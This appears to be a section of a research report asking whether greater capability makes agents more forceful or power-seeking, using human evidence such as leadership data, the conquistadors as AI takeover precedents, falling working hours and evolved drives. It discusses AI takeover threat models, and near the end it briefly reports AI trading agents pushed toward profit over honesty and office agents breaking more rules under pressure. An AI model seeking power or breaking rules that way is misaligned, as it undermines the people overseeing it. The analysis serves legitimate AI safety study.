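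The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more general reason why more intelligent people aren't always more powerful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. The US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, and he would lose most of that power if they stopped, however clever he was.

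Patel also points out a problem with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, because by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition is close to what this report means by capability. It covers more than IQ tests measure, since charm, stamina and a good memory for faces also help people reach their goals. So the modest link between IQ and leadership probably understates the link between capability and power. But if we count someone as capable because he is powerful, the link between capability and power becomes true by definition.

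### Whether people have the drives that Omohundro predicted

Instrumental convergence suggests a different test. Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves and become more rational, and he cited people's efforts at self-improvement as evidence. Stuart Armstrong and co-authors examined his argument as a case study and looked at people who make no such effort.

Humans are not consistent maximisers. Financial traders perhaps come closest, since they try to maximise their expected earnings, but they do so only at work. Most people don't often try to become more rational, and some avoid it. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people "more fit to act for Satan". Others dull their minds for pleasure or leave high-powered careers. Armstrong and co-authors reason that if people who seek self-improvement count in favour of Omohundro's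 thesis, those who don't should count against it, unless his idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

Defenders of Omohundro reply that he never said people maximise money. A banker who leaves to teach primary school may be doing what serves her goals best. They add that he treats rationality as an instrumental goal, and people often give up instrumental goods for things they want for their own sake. Someone who spends her savings on a holiday hasn't shown that saving was pointless, and a man who gives up a clear head for an evening of wine may value the evening more.

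Humans also have limited reason to improve themselves, because it takes years to learn a difficult subject, we have few productive decades in which to use it, and our abilities decline with age. An AI system that could improve itself in an afternoon and use the improvement indefinitely would have much more reason to do so.

This reply answers the examples of the banker and the wine drinker, but if everything people do counts as serving some goal they must have had, nothing they do could be evidence against the thesis. Some behaviour does seem to fail by the person's own standards, such as drinking so much that they miss a flight to their daughter's wedding. Cotton's behaviour is harder to call a failure, because if he cared about salvation above all and believed that learning endangered it, avoiding learning was a sensible means to his goal.

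The examples show that people can be generally intelligent without a strong drive to become more rational. But they are stories about humans in general, so they don't show whether the drive grows with capability. For that, we would need to compare people of different ability and see whether the more able ones came closer to maximising.

### Beyond the human range

Even very good data on people would be hard to extend to much more capable agents, because people are all rather similar in ability. A physics professor and someone who left school at 15 can both hold a conversation and plan a holiday, which no chimpanzee can do. The gap between any two healthy adults is small compared with the gap between humans and other apes, and might be small compared with the gap between humans and some future AI system.

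A relationship that is weak over a short range can have a large effect over a long one. With a correlation of 0.27, someone with an IQ of 130 will on average be a stronger leader than only about 71% of people. If the same linear relationship held for an agent 150 points above the human average, that agent would be a stronger leader than more than 99% of people. But if we extend Simonton's curve instead, the agent would have no influence, because nobody could understand it.

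The two predictions are nearly opposite, and both come from research on ordinary humans. IQ scores also describe how people rank against one another, so it isn't clear what a score of 250 would mean. Simonton's theory also assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, since that might seem condescending or unsophisticated. An AI system that could adjust its explanation to each listener might not have this problem.

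The data also come from people, who share most of their basic drives because they share an evolutionary history. If a delivery firm fitted all its vans with a device that limited them to 60 miles per hour, anyone studying them would find almost no relationship between engine size and top speed, but that finding would not hold for vans without the device. Similarly, tiredness, boredom and fondness for other people may limit ambition in clever people as much as in anyone else.

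The shared drives could also mislead us in the opposite direction. Many people enjoy status for its own sake, so when a clever politician seeks office, it is hard to tell how much of her ambition comes from reasoning about what she could do there. An AI system without that enjoyment might seek less power than an equally clever human. Pinker and LeCun could be right about this even if LeCun is wrong about who runs companies.

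Finally, people hold one another back. Even the cleverest person alive is outnumbered by billions of others who are nearly as clever and can call the police. Such a person may live quietly partly because a more forceful approach would be too likely to fail, like Carlsmith's employee, who stays honest while her chance of success is only 50%.

A commenter on Patel's essay argues that AI systems may escape this limit. Genius physicists and gifted politicians are usually different people, and they need each other's help to do anything very large. An AI system could in principle have both kinds of ability and run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goal. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single system will outwit the rest of the world. One clever human among many is a poor model for either scenario.

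Many brilliant people have no strong wish to dominate, so the human data refute the claim that high intelligence always brings one. But we can't use those data to estimate how often an AI system would have both. Large-company chief executives stood out more for their combination of traits than for any single trait, and the median chief executive's combined score was higher than that of 95% of men. Companies had to search for people who happened to have that combination, whereas AI developers can try to train intelligence, initiative and persistence into the same system. Those traits could vary independently in people without being hard to combine in a machine.

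## What history is taken to show

Living people are too alike in ability to show how a much more capable agent would behave, but history includes larger differences. A few hundred Europeans with steel and horses helped bring down two empires, and humans control far more of the planet than any other animal. Workers in rich countries also produce many times as much per hour as their great-great-grandparents did.

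People often cite the conquests and the rise of humanity as warnings about advanced AI. The history of work is less alarming, because people who became able to produce more also chose to work less. The three are easier to compare if we separate an agent's forcefulness from its scale of effect, which is how much of the world changes because of what it does, whether or not it wanted the changes.

### Small armies and large empires

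*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three European commanders of the early 1500s who took control of huge territories with small forces. Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. He concludes that a modest lead in technology and cunning is sometimes enough.

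| Commander | Region and dates | European troops | Epidemic disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final siege | Smallpox from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro | Peru, from 1532 | 168 on arrival | Already widespread when he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Indian Ocean ports, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Played no part |

Kokotajlo took most of these figures from Wikipedia, but historians' figures for Cortés are similar. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, part of a history textbook, says he had about 600 men and eleven ships. Fitch's *Some Interpretive Ideas* (2004) says Cortés occupied the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, on 8 November 1519, lost two thirds of his men when its people drove him out in June 1520, and retook the city in August 1521 after an eleven-week siege.

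Cortés was certainly forceful, persistent and ambitious, and he overrode constraints whenever they got in his way. McCaa (1995) points out in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that his licence allowed him to explore the country and bring back captives, but he chose to conquer it. He destroyed his own ships so that his men couldn't retreat. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors.

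The example of Cortés doesn't show that his capability made him ambitious. Many Spaniards could have bought a horse and a steel sword and sailed west, but most of them stayed at home. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books, including one by the historian Stefan Rinke, who calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles who hoped to make their fortunes in the Americas. If so, his ambition probably had more to do with his position in Spanish society than with any unusual ability.

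Some powers also had the capability without the drive. Kokotajlo considers whether Europeans conquered so much because they wanted to and others didn't, in the discussion under *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the follow-up to his essay. He finds this implausible for the Ottomans and the Indian states, which he thinks would have seized the Indian Ocean trade if they could have. He makes an exception for China, which had long-range ships and apparently could have seized the trade, but gave up its treasure fleet.

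Kokotajlo also asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it, and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards must have had better strategy and diplomacy as well as better weapons. But the warriors might also have failed because they didn't want to conquer Mexico. The thought experiment changes both who holds the weapons and what they are trying to do, so we can't use it to learn which of the two matters.

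The best evidence that capability increased anyone's drive comes from Pizarro, who interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. Knowing how a few hundred men had seized an emperor made Pizarro more capable, and presumably also made conquering an empire seem like a sensible thing to try. Like Carlsmith's employee, he could pursue a goal harder because his chances had improved, without wanting anything new.

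### Allies and disease

The Spaniards were a small part of the forces that won. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long fought the Aztecs. Fitch considers the Tlaxcalans as responsible as the Spaniards for the city's destruction. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

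Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were crucial. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. This is plausible, but it makes the cases harder to use as evidence about individual agents, because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and probably did not see themselves as a resource Cortés had acquired.

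The role of disease is more disputed. Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in the spring of 1520, with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and spread to Tenochtitlan that autumn. McCaa thinks it killed a much larger share of the population than outbreaks in Europe did, though less than half. Smallpox killed leaders on both sides. Cuitlahuac, the ruler whose forces had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, died after 80 days in power. The Tlaxcalan ruler who had done most to keep his people loyal to Cortés also died, but after their loyalty was secure.

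After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He argues that Cortés controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and estimates that Cortés had a more than 10% chance of winning without it, possibly more than 50%.

The timing doesn't clearly favour him, though. Cortés occupied the capital before the epidemic, but he also lost it before the epidemic arrived, and the siege that finally succeeded came afterwards. Kokotajlo also relied partly on William Prescott's history from the 1840s, and Dyck's complaint is that writers have followed Prescott for too long in telling the story as the deeds of a few bold Europeans.

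Albuquerque is a better example of conquest without disease. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a book review, agrees that he came to dominate Asian sea trade without the help of disease. But Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* notes that the Portuguese had a real advantage in naval warfare and took most of their bases from small and weak states. They got Macao, on the coast of China, through bribery and negotiation. Their willingness to use force apparently depended a good deal on how strong the other side was.

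### Who gets into the history books

These cases have a more basic problem as evidence about drive. Suppose there are 1,000 capable commanders and 1,000 mediocre ones, and 100 in each group badly want an empire. Only those 200 try, and five succeed, all of them capable. The 900 capable commanders who didn't badly want an empire live quietly and leave little trace. Every conqueror in the history books will then be both capable and driven, even though capable commanders were no more likely than mediocre ones to want an empire.

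To find out whether capability increases drive, we would need to know whether capable commanders were more likely than mediocre ones to want conquest, which we can't learn from a list of conquerors.

Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that three such successes from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures to set against them, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that his commanders were just lucky. It doesn't help with the question of drive, because he still chose his cases by who had conquered something.

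There were also more failures than the famous cases suggest. Asked about them after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Dyck describes two larger failures. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 and then lost it. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534 and failed despite his drive. He led his men and a large number of enslaved people through the snows of the Andes, where many of them died, and then discovered that a rival had already founded a Spanish town at Quito.

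Even among the winners, fame doesn't match what people did. Alvarado is often called the conqueror of Guatemala, but he spent only six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541, and his brother Jorge brought more of it under Spanish control. The conquerors also wrote much of the record. Cortés wrote to the Spanish king to excuse his disobedience and secure his reward, so he had reason to emphasise his own determination and say less about the epidemic. McCaa notes that smallpox takes up half a page of the roughly 250 pages of letters.

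The conquests are therefore good evidence that a driven group with a modest advantage can sometimes take a great deal very quickly, but weak evidence that capability produces the drive.

### How humans came to dominate other animals

Humans dominate other animals, as their use of land and energy shows. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but people now use energy from fuel, dams and other sources at an average rate of about 2,500 watts each. No other animal uses nearly as much energy beyond what its own body runs on. The argument about AI is that our intelligence gave us this control, so systems much more intelligent than we are might end up with similar control over us.

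The argument is fairly strong as a claim about the scale of agents' effects. Chimpanzees also want food, safety and status, and some of them pursue these things quite violently, but they have never cleared large parts of a continent to grow wheat. The difference seems to come mainly from human abilities, particularly how well we cooperate and pass on what we learn.

The argument from history is much weaker as a claim about forcefulness. Half the habitable land became farms through the actions of billions of people with small, changeable and often conflicting aims, and nobody set out to produce that result. Families cleared fields to feed their children or dug ditches to water their crops, and merchants bought the surplus. Similarly, orangutans lose forest to palm oil plantations partly because people want biscuits, and those people would be sorry to learn of the harm.

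Human drives also seem to have changed far less than human power. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old, and most of the growth in energy use has come since 1800. People in 1800 had much the same brains and desires as we do, yet humanity now uses about 30 times as much energy as it did then, with only about eight times as many people. So people can have a much larger effect on the world without a matching increase in how hard anyone tries.

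A good objection is that societies that expanded tended to displace those that didn't, so the process as a whole may have favoured expansion even if few people cared about it. This is close to the argument that markets will select forceful AI systems. But the pressure here comes from competition between groups, which gives no reason to think that a more intelligent member of any group would be greedier than its neighbours.

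Human history is a single example, and all humans share a set of evolved desires. It shows that agents with ordinary desires can take over most of a planet if they have enough power. An equally powerful agent that wanted very little might leave the planet alone.

### Working less and consuming more

A person who can produce more in an hour has a choice that a conqueror seldom faces, because she can have the same things as before and go home early. If greater capability always made people press harder for what they want, we might expect them to work at least as long as before. Over the past century and a half, they have worked much less. Economic historians' estimates of annual hours per worker look roughly like this:

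| Country | 1870 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,280 | 1,350 |
| France | 3,170 | 1,510 |
| United States | 3,100 | 1,760 |
| United Kingdom | 2,760 | 1,670 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because the early ones cover full-time industrial workers and the recent ones include part-timers. But even full-time workers now have shorter days, free Saturdays and paid holidays.

Birth rates fell too. People who could afford to feed more children than any of their ancestors mostly chose to have fewer. American women had about seven children each in 1800 (counting only white women, for whom the records are better), about three and a half in 1900, and about 1.6 today. In South Korea the figure fell from about six in 1960 to below one, while the country went from poor to rich.

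Americans work over 40% fewer hours a year than they did in 1870, but they consume far more. Average income per person, adjusted for inflation, is more than ten times what it was then, and people spend most of it.

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He was right, since American income per person is already six or seven times its 1930 level. He also thought people would by then work only about 15 hours a week, and mainly because they would feel lost without a job, but American employees in private firms still average about 34 hours.

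To see where Keynes went wrong, suppose a worker in 1930 works 48 hours a week, and output per hour then rises eightfold. A satisficer whose standard never changed would need to work only 6 hours to live as he did in 1930. At Keynes's 15 hours, he could live two and a half times as well. At 36 hours, he could live six times as well, which is close to what happened. People cut their working hours by about a quarter and used the rest of the gain to buy things.

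Keynes distinguished between needs we feel regardless of what other people have and the desire to be ahead of them, which he accepted might have no limit. He probably went wrong in thinking that the needs would soon be met. In 1930 nobody could buy a course of antibiotics or a cheap flight to Spain, so nobody felt poor for lack of them. As people could get more, their idea of enough rose too, but not so much that they kept working 48 hours a week.

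Economists point out that higher pay can lead people to work either less or more. A better-paid worker needs fewer hours to reach any given standard of living, but she also gives up more money for each hour she takes off. Over the long run the first effect has mostly been stronger, and hours have fallen. Comparisons between people at one time don't always show the same pattern. In the United States in the 1890s the worst-paid men worked the longest days, but a century later the best-paid men did. This is evidence against treating the long decline in hours as a general rule that more productive people work less.

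The strongest objection to using these data is that hours of work aren't a clean measure of drive. Unions and governments shortened the working day for everyone, including people who would have liked to keep earning. Most people also work to pay for other things, and someone who leaves the office at five to coach a football team may be trying just as hard at something she cares about more. Parents with two children may put more effort into raising them than their ancestors put into raising seven. The figures show that people put less time into particular goals as those goals became easier to reach, but not that people became less forceful overall.

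### How persistence, ambition and scale of effect come apart

Of the three, only scale of effect clearly grows with capability. It grew when Cortés added allies to his steel and horses, and when farming spread, and it kept growing in rich countries while the working week got shorter. An AI system could therefore have enormous effects on the world without pursuing anything very hard.

Persistence doesn't show the same pattern. Cortés went back to Tenochtitlan after losing most of his men, but Alvarado was just as determined when he kept going through the snow, and he had much less success. The decline in working hours suggests that when a goal becomes easier to reach, people often spend less time on it. This is evidence against the idea that capable agents always keep pursuing a goal as returns fall, although it comes from people, who get tired and have other things to do.

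People seem to grow more ambitious as they become more capable mainly because more looks possible to them. Pizarro had Cortés's success to copy, and modern consumers want things their great-grandparents had never heard of. But greater capability doesn't always raise ambition. China's Ming rulers gave up their great fleet, and most couples who could afford seven children don't want that many. Capability makes larger goals available, but whether an agent adopts them depends on what it already wants.

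The averages are also less reassuring than they look. Spain had several million people in the 1530s, and nearly all of them left the Incas alone, but Pizarro set out to conquer the Incas with 168 men. Even if the typical highly capable agent turns out to be relaxed about its goals, a few exceptions could still do most of the damage.

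## Limits from evolved drives and heuristics

Most Spaniards who could have followed Pizarro stayed home, and most couples who could afford seven children have one or two. One explanation is that people don't have a single goal that all their abilities serve. Evolution gave them separate drives and many rules of thumb, and different ones govern their behavior at different times. If so, people are moderate largely because of how their motivation works, and an agent that didn't evolve might not be moderate.

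### How evolution produced many drives and no general aim

Natural selection favours behaviour that helped ancestors leave descendants in their own environments. It can't adjust one person's behaviour to a situation her ancestors never faced. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) therefore call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Fitness means success at passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry.

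LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives taste as an example. If our sense of taste adjusted to promote fitness, someone who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Human taste suits a world where calories were scarce, and people still have it now that chocolate is cheap.

A very simple organism can manage with fixed responses, such as growing towards light. More complicated animals have drives, and work out for themselves how to satisfy them. *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that evolution gave people hunger rather than an instinct for opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. A hungry person who knows about fridges can work out how to get the food. Drives are also much easier to learn from than a general aim such as leaving many descendants, because a meal relieves hunger within minutes,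 while people learn how many great-grandchildren they have too late to change their behaviour.

Most drives weaken when a person satisfies them, an effect called satiation. Suppose a woman has three drives and always acts on the strongest, and that each hour she spends on one drive halves its strength while the other two each grow by 1.

| Hour | Hunger | Wish for company | Curiosity | What she does |
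|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | Eats |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Sees friends |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 7 | Reads |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Eats |

Anyone who thought she had only one goal would find her fickle. Suppose she becomes a better cook, so that the first meal removes her hunger completely. In the fourth hour her hunger has only reached 2, so she goes back to her friends. She now spends less time on food because she is more capable. Greater capability therefore needn't weaken the limit set by satiation, and may even make it take effect sooner.

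Circumstances also help determine which drive is dominant. A man lost in a desert may think about nothing but water, then go days without thinking about it once he is home. The smell of bread, an insult or a crying baby can each make a different drive dominant.

We can see that people get full without knowing how our ancestors lived, so that observation holds even if evolutionary psychology tells untestable stories, as its critics often say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists this objection, and it is easy to invent an ancestral benefit for almost any habit. The evolutionary explanation matters mainly when we want to guess which other agents will have the same pattern.

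Executing adaptations is not simply how organisms maximise fitness, and the difference shows in new situations. People still prefer the taste of cheeseburgers even where obesity is a greater danger than famine. A chess program also only executes instructions, but a good one searches for a winning move even in a position that nobody has ever played.

### Whether anyone maximises descendants

Birth control is an even clearer test. People adopted it in huge numbers and mostly consider it a great improvement, though anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would avoid it.

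In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes the same point with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a calculating device that did everything the enjoyment originally did for your fitness, but better. You would probably refuse. You would also refuse to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible, though a true fitness maximiser would gladly accept.

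One commenter on Soares's post argued that if men were trying to maximise their number of descendants, they would pay sperm banks to take their donations, rather than being paid. Another looked into this and found it less decisive than it first seems, because sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, customers pass over many of those accepted, and the rules about abstaining between donations make it harder to find a partner. He still counted it as evidence that men are not maximisers. A third pointed out that a rich woman could have her eggs removed and pay other women to carry 50 or 100 of her children, which almost nobody tries to do.

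Shoshannah Tekofsky defended the opposite view, arguing that humans are mediocre fitness maximisers whose environment has changed too quickly for them. She said she knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with the quality and number of their children in mind. In her view, many seemingly useless pleasures also improve fitness by helping people regulate their moods. She added that a woman who paid for 100 surrogate births would face public disgust, and her children might suffer for it. She expected that after a few generations in a stable environment, most people would descend from those who wanted children for their own sake.

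Her critics replied that parents who care about the quality of their children's lives usually aren't thinking about fitness. Poorer countries tend to have higher birth rates, so a fitness maximiser would at least have to consider raising many poor children with few options. Most parents find this horrible. Tekofsky also described how, during her first pregnancy, she began to feel like part of an organism that spans generations. A commenter replied that a fitness maximiser wouldn't have needed the pregnancy to feel this way, because she would already have cared about her cousins in the same way, only less. Tekofsky's experience sounds more like a drive to care for one's own children, triggered by pregnancy.

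Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients don't seem to have tried to have as many children as possible. The commenter who raised this example knew of none who had spent any of their considerable wealth on surrogates. The doctors took an opportunity at work and otherwise lived like other doctors.

Tekofsky changed her mind and marked the essay *Deprecated*, but left it online. She explained that she had been using "optimizer" in its everyday sense. We might say a student who studies all day but spends one evening a week with his girlfriend is optimising for grades, but in the strict sense he isn't, because he gives up some expected marks for something else he wants. She was right that a few people pursue large families with great dedication, and someone can be very forceful without being a maximiser.

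The debate shows that people don't maximise fitness, but not that they lack general aims. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution gave people at least one abstract, long-term goal, which is social status. Many people plan for decades to gain prestige, in careers that didn't exist when our drives evolved, and they recognise status whether it comes from money, mathematics or posts on an internet forum. By contrast, a man who finds a woman attractive because she looks young and healthy will usually still find her attractive if he learns that she is infertile. His desire depends on features that were associated with fertility, while the desire for status seems to depend on understanding what status is.

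The essay's author later called it badly written and defended only the narrower claim that evolution can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a goal, which seems right. One commenter objected that most people have a loose collection of status-related motives rather than a precise target, and another thought people more often seek enough status than as much as possible. But of the common human drives, status is the most worrying in a very capable agent, because a person who understands more ways to be admired will see more things to want, while learning to cook better doesn't make anyone hungrier. Status also depends partly on rank, so a rival's success can revive the drive after it has been satisfied.

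### Wanting something and failing to pursue it well

People often pursue their goals badly even when they are not distracted by others. Anna Salamon (2010) listed eight useful things that people don't do automatically in *Humans are not automatically strategic*. Roughly, they don't:

- ask themselves what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and track their progress
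- feel curious about information that would help
- gather that information
- test many different methods, including ones they aren't used to
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best
- check that they really want the goal, and settle their doubts in advance
- use their surroundings and their friends to keep themselves motivated

For example, people spend years training for a career "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day keep using two fingers. Salamon was replying to a post about an aspiring comedian who wants nothing else in life but prepares by watching old cartoons.

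Salamon argues that people often pursue their goals ineffectively because most ways of pursuing a goal don't work, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong. A child can fail a calculus test without being afraid of success. She adds that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people very strongly towards the few methods that would work. People are also better at working out what would help than at feeling motivated to do it. Similarly, Salamon knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, but she still feels uncomfortable walking on it.

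This is a failure of strategy, and the comedian may still want success desperately. He would score low on goal-directedness as Everitt and colleagues define it, because he uses little of his ability, and he would score higher if someone taught him to plan.

Poor strategy can be hard to tell from weak desire, though. The comedian may mainly want to feel like a comedian, and the cartoons do that well enough. Giving him a better plan is one way to find out. If he learns that working comedians perform several nights a week and signs up for the next open-mic night, his strategy was the problem. If he agrees with the plan but goes back to watching cartoons, he probably didn't want to be a comedian as much as he said. Salamon's seventh item allows for this, since some people have never checked whether their goal is really theirs.

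If the problem is poor strategy, greater capability will probably remove this limit. None of the eight steps on the list requires a new desire, and an AI system can work through them all whenever its instructions include them, although this takes time and computation. People with huge ambitions may currently do little harm because they pursue them so badly, and we shouldn't expect an agent that plans well to be limited in the same way.

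### Caring what others think

Even people who plan well seldom treat everyone around them as obstacles or tools. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) attributes this mainly to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. When you talk to someone you like, it makes you feel good if they seem pleased with you and bad if they seem displeased. He thinks this generalises, so that merely imagining their reaction has some of the same effect.

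A drive for approval would explain why people follow rules when nobody is watching, and take pride in it. It would also explain a lot of human persistence. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has to study chemistry now, though she won't have the job for years. Byrnes claims that her motivation is almost always immediate, such as pride in being a future doctor. Someone saving up for a car similarly enjoys telling friends about the plan. On this view, the drive for approval both restrains people and gets them to carry out long plans, so someone who lost it entirely might become more ruthless but less hard-working.

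Byrnes points out elsewhere that the desire for approval can make people honest or ruthless, according to what their friends admire, so how well it restrains someone depends on whose approval they want. Approval is also one of four kinds of social reward he describes in *Social drives 1*. Another is schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune.

Byrnes's account fits ordinary experience well, but the details are speculative. It relies on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, that nobody has identified yet. A commenter asked how social punishment began, since if people punish rule-breakers to win approval, somebody must already have approved of punishing them. Byrnes replied that people first got angry at those who made their lives worse in ordinary ways, and others then learned to read anger at a behaviour as a sign of disapproval.

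The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed a historical origin for such restraint in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) and later books. Many foraging bands have no chief who can give orders. Boehm thought this was because foragers, like other people, are inclined to dominate others but hate being dominated, so the rest of the band unites against anyone who tries to take charge. They start with gossip and mockery. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, move away from him, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him.

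Some bands restrain a hunter before he tries to dominate the others. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), the anthropologist Richard Lee describes how the !Kung insult the meat when a hunter brings home a large animal, complaining that it is thin and hardly worth carrying. They told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat may come to think of himself as a chief, and that the insults keep him gentle.

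Boehm argues in his later work that this changed what people are like. If bands kept killing or expelling men who couldn't control their urge to dominate, then over many generations people who could control it, or who cared more about their reputation, would have left more descendants. Restraint that was at first imposed by others would have become partly people's own motive. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the related cultural argument that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to spread norms.

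The evidence that people inherited a reluctance to dominate others is much weaker than the evidence that many bands restrain bullies. Recent foragers may differ from ancient ones, and some foraging societies, such as those on the Pacific coast of North America, had hereditary chiefs and slaves. Kings and emperors also appeared once people farmed and stored wealth, which would be surprising if evolution had given everyone a strong inner reluctance to dominate. Much of the restraint probably always came from other people.

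*Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, distinguishes status gained through aggression and threats (dominance) from status gained by being competent or useful (prestige). A hunter who shares his meat and talks modestly about it can have plenty of prestige. A wish for approval might therefore lead ambitious people towards goals that others value without making them any less ambitious.

### When one need silences the others

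If competing needs keep people moderate, people should become more extreme when one need far outweighs the rest. Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Psychology of Extremism* that this happens in cases ranging from terrorism to extreme dieting and dangerous sports. Ordinarily, people look for ways to meet one need without doing too much damage to the others. A person who wants to be thin, but also wants to stay healthy and enjoy dinner with friends, may eat a little less. If being thin comes to matter far more to her than anything else, she may starve herself.

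Suppose a man can think of 16 ways to advance a political cause. His wish to stay safe rules out half, his wish to be at home with his family rules out half of the rest, and his dislike of hurting people halves what remains, leaving two. If the cause becomes so important to him that these other wishes no longer count, all 16 are open to him. He will then spend more time on the cause and be readier to use violence for it, though he is no more capable than before. These two components of forcefulness rise together because the same concerns had limited both.

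Laboratory work gives some support to the idea that goals suppress each other. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting All Else*, found that briefly reminding people of a goal they were committed to made their other goals come to mind less easily. Being reminded of a goal is much less extreme than joining a terrorist group, but the result suggests a way in which commitment could suppress other concerns.

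This explanation would be circular if the only evidence that one need has taken over were the extreme behaviour it is meant to explain. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the other needs separately, ideally before the behaviour starts. The behaviour may also be due mostly to the strength of the dominant need, and less to the loss of the others.

An extreme cause may also satisfy other needs. A militant group can give a lonely young man friends, meals and admiration, and his wish for approval then also motivates him to serve the cause. So having many drives moderates an agent only if those drives conflict. This is a reason to worry about any agent, human or not, that lives among others who all reward the same behaviour.

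### Agents without this history

Training could give AI systems competing motives, and to some extent it seems to have done so already, even though they don't get hungry and have no history of living in foraging bands.

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often weigh one concern against another. Byrnes accepts that such models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval, and traces this to their imitation of people. Developers then train the models to meet several goals at once, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. The trading agents that Arike and colleagues tested seem to have had competing motives, since appeals to honesty and harmlessness drew them away from maximising profit.

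The analogy with evolution may also be a poor guide to how training works. In the comments on Soares's post, Quintin Pope argued that evolution could shape only the brain's reward system and ways of learning, and people then formed their values during their own lives. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its results, so it acts directly on the finished system. Their models will also have a concept of human values.

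James Payor replied that gradient descent can't adjust a model's values separately from the rest of the model. It keeps whatever small changes improve the results, so it is likely to build a mess, much as evolution did. Payor meant this as a warning that AI systems may end up with unintended goals. But a system with a mess of partly conflicting tendencies is also less likely to pursue any one goal at the expense of everything else.

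Having several rewards isn't enough to moderate a system. Suppose a system has ten hours, and earns 3 points for each hour on one task and 2 points for each hour on another. If it maximises the total, it will spend all ten hours on the first task, as if it had only one reward. If instead each task stops earning points after five hours, the system will spend five hours on each and gain nothing from an eleventh. This satiation moderates the system. Even then, a maximiser might use its spare time to make sure it had earned the points, like the imaginary AI that surrounded a star with machinery to check on a coin.

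Training on text doesn't give a language model satiation in the usual sense either. A model can write convincingly about a tired man who wants to go home, and one model wrote that it was giving up on its tasks. But language models have no internal state that runs down during the day and recovers overnight. Whether they stop depends on what they have learned to write next, which more training or a different instruction can change.

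Competing concerns in current models also seem fairly easy to suppress. More emphatic instructions kept Arike and colleagues' trading agents focused on profit, and pressure to finish led Lee and colleagues' office agents to break more rules. Kruglanski and colleagues describe similar suppression in people, but in models a few lines of text can cause it.

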